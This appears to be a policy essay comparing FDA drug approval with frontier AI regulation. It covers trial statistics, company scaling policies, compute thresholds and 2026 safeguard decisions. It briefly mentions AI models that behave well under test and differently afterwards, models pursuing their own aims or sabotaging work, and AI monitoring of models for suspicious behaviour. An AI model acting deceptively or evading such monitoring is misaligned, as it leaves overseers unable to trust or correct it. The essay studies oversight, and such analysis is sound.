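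The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. The drug was an effective sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and misleading advertising since 1959, and the disaster gave his stalled bill the votes it needed. The 1938 Act had also been slow to pass, with a first version dating from 1933. FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) recalls that Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937 but still had not acted. Both times, reformers had already drafted stronger rules, but Congress passed them only after deaths or injuries.

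### What a trial can miss

Suppose a company gives a drug to 3,000 patients and none of them develops liver failure. If the true chance of liver failure is *p* for each patient, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set

(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, and a good shortcut is to divide three by the number of patients:

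| Patients with no cases | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1 in 27 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If no one in a trial of 3,000 people has liver failure, that result is still compatible with up to 10,000 cases once ten million people take the drug, though the true number may well be zero.

A drug's effect on common illnesses is even harder to detect, because some patients would have fallen ill anyway. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack during a trial and a new painkiller raises this to 1.5%. With 1,500 patients in each group, the company should expect about 15 heart attacks among those not taking the drug and 22 or 23 among those taking it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need more than 15,000 patients in total. Something similar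 happened with the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999. Millions of people had used it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a longer trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

Most trials used to support approval are smaller than the ones in these examples. They typically enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, so they would miss even a common harm if it took years to appear. Companies also tend to exclude people who are very old, pregnant or taking many other medicines, though these people may need the drug later.

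### Harm found after approval

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues measured how often drugs have safety problems that the trials missed. They followed 222 new drugs, which the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and found new safety problems with 32% of them. The 123 safety events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 public safety communications and three withdrawals (Brennan, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 2017).

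Most of the drugs in that third stayed on sale because doctors could manage the risk once they knew about it. Only about 1% of the drugs were so harmful that they had to be withdrawn. The figures leave out any harm that nobody has noticed yet, and they count warnings rather than injured patients.

Problems were more common with drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, had reported a similar pattern in 2008 and suspected that reviewers were rushing. The FDA disputed some of his data. Yet Downing and colleagues also found about half as many problems among drugs that took less than 200 days to review. The likely explanation is that straightforward drugs get through quickly, while a deadline can push officials to decide a difficult case before they are ready, so a fast review is not itself a bad sign.

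Problems were also more common after "accelerated approval", which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early indicator, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69%) later needed some safety action, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. This count includes ordinary label warnings, so the 69% is not comparable with Downing's 32%.

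The company is supposed to fill the gaps in the evidence after approval. Companies had to do at least one follow-up study for 88% of the 110 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. But some of these were laboratory or animal studies. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that companies had no duty to do any new study in patients for a third of the same drugs.

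Companies are often slow to do even the studies they have promised. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments and had submitted another eight studies for the FDA to check. A company waiting for approval loses money every day that a trial runs late, but once the drug is on sale, it has little to gain from finishing a study that might produce a boxed warning. The FDA's threat to withdraw the drug is not very convincing, because withdrawal would hurt patients who depend on it. A regulator that allows the release of an AI model on condition that the developer tests it further should expect the same problem.

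### The cost of waiting

Critics of the FDA argue that its caution kills more people than it saves. Patients harmed by a bad drug can be identified and may sue or testify before Congress, while those who die because a good drug is still in trials usually don't know that it exists. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore demand too much evidence.

In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the first influential attempt to measure this cost. He found that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He attributed most of the drop to the law. He also found little sign that the law had kept useless drugs off the market, and concluded that it had made consumers worse off.

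Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that other countries saw declines too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain to separate the causes. Companies got fewer new drugs for their research money in both countries, but the fall was much steeper in the United States, and the economists estimated that the 1962 amendments had at least doubled the cost of a new drug. So Peltzman seems to have been right that the law reduced the supply of new drugs, though he overstated the effect.

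His claims about ineffective drugs were weaker. The amendments also applied to medicines already on sale, and the FDA, with help from panels of scientists, spent two decades reviewing them. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years, which suggests that experience alone is a poor way to find out whether a medicine works.

The critics' favourite example is beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for people who had survived a heart attack, and said it could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Europeans had been using beta-blockers for years, so the critics asked how many people had died while the FDA was deciding whether to approve timolol.

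The supposed delay in approving beta-blockers for heart attack patients probably caused far fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. The first convincing trial of timolol after heart attacks came out in April 1981, only seven months before the FDA approved that use. American doctors could already prescribe propranolol, another beta-blocker, which had been on sale since the 1960s for other heart conditions. The best evidence for the FDA's critics is a 1975 trial suggesting that practolol, a beta-blocker sold in Britain, prevented deaths after heart attacks. But practolol also damaged the eyes of hundreds of patients, some of whom went blind, and caused dangerous scarring in the abdomen. Animal tests had not revealed either harm, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug from general use. The FDA was slow to approve beta-blockers in the 1970s, and this may well have caused deaths, but a faster agency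 could have approved practolol.

Later studies are more precise because they look at one change at a time. From 1992 companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews got much faster. Tomas Philipson and three other economists estimated that the faster access saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life, even if the change caused all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. This is good evidence for hiring enough reviewers, but it is less relevant to whether the FDA should accept weaker trials, because the fees did not change the legal standard of evidence.

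In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strong the evidence for a drug should be by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. Standard trials allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. They found that the FDA should accept a chance of around 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only between 1% and 2% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. By their calculation, the FDA is too strict with some drugs and too lax with others.

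Delay would affect AI developers differently from drug companies. A drug company can wait years for approval because a patent protects its product for 20 years from filing. AI developers usually replace their best model within a year, so a review as long as a drug trial would amount to a ban.

### Changes to the evidence in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently moved towards the critics' position for most products. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out these tests for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of modern drugs, in favour of computer models and human cells grown in the laboratory. That June it created vouchers for drugs it considers a national priority, promising a decision within one or two months. In November its commissioner, Marty Makary, and his colleague Vinay Prasad described a way to approve treatments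 made for a patient's own mutation. A company could rely on a convincing biological explanation and good results in a handful of people, since there would be too few patients for an ordinary trial.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Makary and Prasad announced that the FDA would normally ask for one main trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two main trials. A 1997 law already allowed this, and many drugs, especially for cancer and rare diseases, had reached the market that way.

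Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose companies put 1,000 drugs into final trials, of which 300 really work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time:

| | One trial | Two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass | 270 | 243 |
| Useless drugs that pass | About 18 | Fewer than 1 |

The second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs but also loses 27 good ones, and adds cost and sometimes years of delay. Makary and Prasad argue that modern biology offers other ways to check whether a result is real. That is plausible for a drug whose mechanism scientists understand, and the supporting evidence should catch some of the 18. But with one trial, reviewers have to judge how good that evidence is instead of looking for a second positive result. A single trial also involves fewer patients, which makes rare side effects harder to find.

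In May 2025 the FDA raised its evidence requirements for covid vaccines, saying it would expect new placebo-controlled trials before approving boosters for healthy people under 65. A regulator with wide discretion over evidence can require more for one product while requiring less for others, and companies may suspect politics in either case.

### What approval regulation depends on

Several researchers and politicians have called for an "FDA for AI". Carpenter and Ezell examine whether the idea could work for frontier models, without judging whether the benefits of the FDA's own system outweigh its drawbacks. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Both parts are necessary because the regulator needs evidence on which to base its decision and the power to stop the company if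 the results are bad.

The combination also leads companies to test more than they would for their own purposes, because they need permission from a regulator that is harder to convince than they are. Drug companies earn most from their newest products and expect to apply again, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that make this work for drugs:

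| Condition | How drugs meet it |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The regulator approves a particular molecule, which is the same in every pill |
| Identifiable companies | One sponsor files the application and answers for it |
| Tests that measure the risk | Doctors know most of the things that go wrong, such as liver damage, and can count them |
| Visible testing | Companies must register drugs under study, and trials take place in hospitals |
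| Visible development | Insurers and doctors will rarely touch an unknown product |
| A manageable industry | There are few enough companies to supervise, and medical professions that enforce standards |

Frontier AI does not easily meet the first condition because people keep changing the product. A customer can train a model further, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either change may make it more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide how much change makes it a new model. It would also learn less from experience. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

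The companies that make the leading models are well known, but far more companies deploy them. Deployers may add their own safeguards or remove existing ones, and they often lack the access and expertise to test the underlying model. The number of developers may stay small because training a frontier model is so expensive, but better methods are making a given level of ability cheaper to reach, so smaller organisations may catch up.

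The third condition is a more serious difficulty. Drug regulators can usually list the possible harms and estimate how likely each one is. AI testers may be able to identify a danger without being able to estimate its probability, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Testers often look for dangers by attacking the model as a criminal might, but they can only try the attacks they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They add that a model, unlike a molecule, might behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

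A developer can test a model and keep the results to itself, but it would struggle to hide a very large training run, because this needs a huge data centre and the company that owns the computers would notice. National approval would protect people less than it does with drugs, because a developer could move to a country with weaker rules and the harm might spread across borders. Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model could still do harm, because someone could steal it and use it.

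Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of good measures of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles, but insist that none of this is "an impossibility result". The FDA began in 1906 with no power to approve drugs in advance, and took most of a century to develop its present methods. Competition between countries did not lower standards either, since Europe gradually adopted stricter rules like America's. Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter measures, such as registering models and reporting incidents, and learning from them, but admit that this would be a poor plan if the first serious mistake were catastrophic.

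Legislation may be able to supply some of the missing conditions, as it did for drugs. The FDA could see trials largely because the rules that followed thalidomide made companies report them. Before that, Merrell could give an experimental drug to thousands of people and keep poor records of who had taken it. A legislature could similarly require AI developers to register their models and open their test results to inspectors. But it cannot create a valid test in the same way. When Congress demanded well-controlled drug trials in 1962, medical researchers had already been running them since the 1940s.

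### Which product an AI regulator would approve

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more optimistic. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers. It wants a regulator to approve these AI models before release, because a flaw in one can spread to thousands of products built on it. Since nobody yet knows what the tests should be, the regulator would at first ask mainly for openness and exploratory evidence, and set firm standards as it learned. Sensitive uses, such as medicine, might need a second approval.

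The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) summarises a discussion among experts who did not always agree. AI Now, an American group critical of large technology companies, thinks the FDA's methods fit particular applications much better than the models underlying them. A regulator can test whether a program that reads X-rays is safe and works, but listing every possible harm from a general model in advance is "potentially intractable". For general models, AI Now would draw on financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and would at least require developers to document how they built the models.

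Much of this disagreement comes from thinking about different harms. A regulator worried that a hospital's software will overlook sick patients should test the software in hospitals. But checking each application would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, because the ability is in the model and the person misusing it would not seek approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute has the better answer for this second danger, provided that someone can devise a test for it.

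*Certified Safe* would intervene even earlier. It borrows mainly from aircraft certification and would require developers to get permission before training any model above a large compute threshold. The developer would have to estimate how the model's abilities would progress, then agree with the regulator during training on what it must prove before release. This resembles an investigational application more than a marketing one, except that an investigational application includes results from animal tests, whereas a developer asking to train a model could offer only forecasts based on smaller models.

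AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute both see approval before sale as the point where a regulator has the most power, but they disagree about how to fund the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends compulsory fees from developers so that the regulator can afford its own experts. AI Now warns that the FDA's fees have made the agency answerable to the companies it reviews, since it has to discuss its budget with them regularly. Philipson found that the fees did speed up reviews, so the more important choice may be who sets them and whether the companies get anything in return.

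AI Now also wants developers to show that their products work. It argues that policymakers have concentrated on the risks of AI and cannot weigh them against the benefits without clear evidence of the benefits, which is still missing. It adds that makers of general-purpose systems are less likely to make claims specific enough to test. Drug approval relies heavily on such claims. The FDA approves cancer drugs that make patients very ill because it can compare the illness with the months of life gained. For a general model, the developer and the regulator would first have to agree on which benefits to count.

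## AI triggers in company policy and in law

Neither American nor European law requires a developer to get a frontier model approved before selling it. Developers have written restrictions for themselves, and legislators have added duties for the largest models and companies. Developers mostly base their triggers on what a model can do, while the laws base theirs on computing power and money, which are easier to measure.

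### What each trigger measures

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The three best-known policies cover overlapping dangers:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems, and for AI that speeds up AI research.
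- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers, and also for manipulating people.

The companies disagree about what belongs on such a list. OpenAI has applied its strictest level to hacking, while Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy in February 2026. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund guess that it no longer expected hacking to cause a catastrophe.

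A capability threshold applies to a model that somebody can test. A compute threshold can apply earlier, because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. For a language model, a good approximation is

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

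The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this as the main example of a compute threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

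President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. Llama 3.1 would have fallen below that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, which shows that one number does not suit every kind of model well. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used 10^26 again in SB 53, a law it passed that year.

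California also limits its strictest duties to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, uses a revenue threshold of $500 million instead.

| Trigger | What it measures | Known before training? | How it can miss |
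|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold (company policies) | What a model can do in tests | No, only a forecast | Testers overlook an ability, or get an ambiguous result |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Computation used in training | Yes, roughly | A small model with better methods, or one trained on a larger model's answers, can be just as able |
| 10^26 FLOP (2023 order, California) | The same | Yes, roughly | The same, and it leaves out more models |
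| $500 million in revenue (California, New York) | Size of the business | Yes | A new company can build a dangerous model before it has sold much |
| $100 million on computing (New York's first version) | Cost of training | Yes, roughly | The same training gets cheaper every year |

Revenue tests spare universities and small firms the cost of complying. However, they may exempt the wrong companies because, as Shavell argues, lawsuits do least to deter firms with few assets. The tests are defensible only as long as small firms cannot afford to build the most dangerous models.

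### How AI Safety Levels borrowed from biology

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at higher levels, as in biosafety. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree.

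The comparison was loose in several ways. Biologists rate organisms and laboratories on separate scales, but an ASL could refer to either a model or its safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic separated the two by using capability thresholds to describe the model and ASLs to describe the protection it needed.

Biosafety levels stop at 4, and laboratories at that level exist, while Anthropic's AI Safety Level (ASL) scale had no fixed top level. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" because it was difficult to specify safeguards for models several generations away. That was reasonable, but it meant that the upper levels covered models nobody had built, whereas the specialists who put *F. tularensis* in Risk Group 3 had decades of patients to learn from.

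The largest difference is in what the precautions are for. A laboratory tries to keep a pathogen inside the building, while an AI company sells access to its model. ASL-3 therefore has two parts. The first protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves. The second deals with customers. In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers for this second part, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page:

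1. Access controls suited to the type of user, with extra vetting for anyone who needs looser restrictions.
2. Classifiers, which are programs that read requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones.
3. Slower and more thorough checks afterwards.
4. Rapid repairs when someone finds a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards.

The first part of ASL-3 is containment as biologists use the word, while the second is more like the checks a pharmacist makes before dispensing a controlled drug.

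### When a danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that any earlier model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it acted as if the model had crossed the threshold, without having established that it had. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology that July, and did the same with GPT-5 in August, without definitive evidence that either could help a novice do severe harm.

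The "cannot rule out" approach reverses the burden of proof. A capability threshold, read literally, restricts a model once there is evidence that it is dangerous. Under this approach, the developer must act once it lacks good evidence that the model is safe, which is closer to how the FDA treats a new drug.

The developers took this approach because their tests no longer gave clear results. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

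Adding filters is a fairly light precaution, but OpenAI's Critical level requires heavier ones. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, with suitable tools but no human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's rules require safeguards even while such a model is under development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

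In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached it. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had, making Astra the first model to get this designation. The early warning gave OpenAI more than three weeks to strengthen its safeguards before this confirmation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

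OpenAI then released Astra, since Critical, the highest level on its scale, requires better safeguards but does not forbid a sale. In late October, less than two months after Astra reached that level, OpenAI designated a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as Critical and released it to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Terra costs a tenth as much per token as Astra, and OpenAI suggests using it for office tasks such as copying details from invoices into accounting software.

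This isn't necessarily reckless, because Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. But the level no longer applies only to a few exceptional models, and if a later model were far better at hacking than Astra, the framework would have no higher level for it. Anthropic's open-ended scale was vague, but it left room for higher levels.

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity makes new weapons hard to develop. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. It allows only vetted people and organisations to use Mythos directly, and offers the public the same model with stricter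 safeguards under the name Fable 5.1.

Mythos 5.2 got the same verdict on CB-2 in November. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet graders have never given a report from these exercises more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have changed it.

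### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Acting on uncertainty worked for ASL-3 because Anthropic was able to put the safeguards in place. The original policy also covered the case where safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's commitment that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

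Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the language about pausing. In place of the old promise, the company publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but protection against theft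 by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the industry. The table of contents lists the ASLs only in an appendix of notes.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and the US government became more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, for example, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

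According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The 2017 framework for dangerous pathogens had the same problem, because officials who referred a project risked losing it.

Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about the change, one critic recalled Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many close observers believed the company had gone back on its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's promises. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They doubt that a report that admitted unacceptable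 risk but justified the release would get the same reaction. They viewed the change negatively at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

They are probably right about that, but the danger is unchanged. If one company cannot reasonably stop alone, the solution is a rule for all companies, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had done too little to get one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this did not restore much, because every company is free to do the same.

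The timing of the change also looked bad. On 10 February Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. If a model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in its new policy and kept only a higher one. This mattered less in practice than it might seem, because Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its more capable models.

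### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic met the higher threshold less than nine months later. The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, due in substantial part to AI's own contribution to research.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the decision through the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are consistent because the first was about a finished model and the second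 was about where the research was heading.

Measurements of past progress would not have settled the question. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that the report's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought the company might have crossed the line by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. A later METR estimate, cited by thezvi, was about 1.9 times, possibly as high as 3. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful.

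A trigger based on a forecast can at least take effect in time. By the time a trend in test scores shows that research has sped up, the research that produced those scores is already finished. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts because they might help competitors. GAO had worried that people would predict too little danger under the pathogen rules, whereas Anthropic predicted a lot. That might be a sign of honesty, but investors may also have been pleased to hear that Anthropic's research was about to speed up.

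The policy required little of Anthropic once it had met the threshold. The company had committed to pursuing the relevant goals on its roadmap, such as keeping central records of important development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced stronger measures on 30 November. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

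### Capability or risk

Unlike a doubling of research speed and the other capability thresholds, rules in other industries often specify how much danger is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 for each year a plant runs, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours.

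Koessler and colleagues call these limits risk thresholds and think they are better in principle than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds relate a company's decisions to the harm that society cares about. They also make it harder for the company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone would also have to decide how much risk of mass death the benefits of AI are worth.

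The group proposes using each kind of threshold for a different purpose. A compute threshold identifies the models that need a closer look. A risk threshold helps set the capability thresholds, and the company then relies mainly on those because it can test whether a model has reached them.

Some invented figures show how the second step might work. Suppose that a regulator will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that each person who seriously attempts one has a 0.01% chance of success without AI. The regulator can then calculate how far a model may improve the chances of those it helps:

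| Serious attempts a year | Attackers stopped from using the model | Acceptable chance of success with the model | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0.015% | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 90% | 0.06% | 6 times |
| 200 | None | 0.0105% | 1.05 times |
| 200 | 90% | 0.015% | 1.5 times |

In the first row, 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.01% chance of success, give a yearly chance of about 0.2% that one succeeds. The model is allowed to raise this to 0.3%, so it can make each attempt up to 50% more likely to succeed. A more capable model is acceptable if safeguards stop most attackers. But nobody knows whether 20 or 200 people a year would try, and if it is 200, the acceptable improvement without safeguards falls from 50% to 5%. The calculation is still useful because it shows people which assumption they disagree about.

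### Warnings before the threshold

Even honest testers will tend to conclude that a model is below a threshold for building an entirely new weapon, perhaps until quite late. They can show that the model is below the threshold by finding one step where it still fails, but to show that it has crossed it, they need evidence about the whole process, which they cannot ethically carry out from start to finish.

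Intermediate warning levels could correct this. They would be based on partial results that testers can collect, such as how much time a novice saves on one difficult step or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would decide beforehand which safeguards each result required. A company may now add safeguards below a threshold, as Anthropic did for models below CB-2, but is not required to.

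Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards, but it did not claim that the model had reached the critical level.

The tests in Anthropic's first policy were supposed to give warning by leaving a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In 2024 the company admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin. Warning levels tied to particular tasks would not need that prediction, but the tasks would have to be hard, since current models pass most of the easy tests and would trigger every warning at once.

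### Rules a company writes for itself

A company can quickly adopt better thresholds or abandon them. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Its reason, to avoid rushed testing, was sensible, and it deserves credit for publishing the lapses. But a nuclear operator that missed an inspection could not change the terms of its own licence.

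Company rules can still change what a company does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pauses in training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. These measures are more demanding than anything in the American laws, but OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its foundation's board decide whether a model passes.

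The laws are harder to ignore than company policies but require less. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a company's own promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers it weaker than the main policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

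The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a dangerous model to be withdrawn from the market. Crossing a compute threshold can therefore have much harsher consequences than under any company policy, but only after officials have examined that model.

The companies themselves now want common rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, from risk assessments to a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the plan includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei accepts that nobody should trust large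 technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution". thezvi supports most of the plan but worries that a company could meet a duty to write risk reports without taking it seriously.

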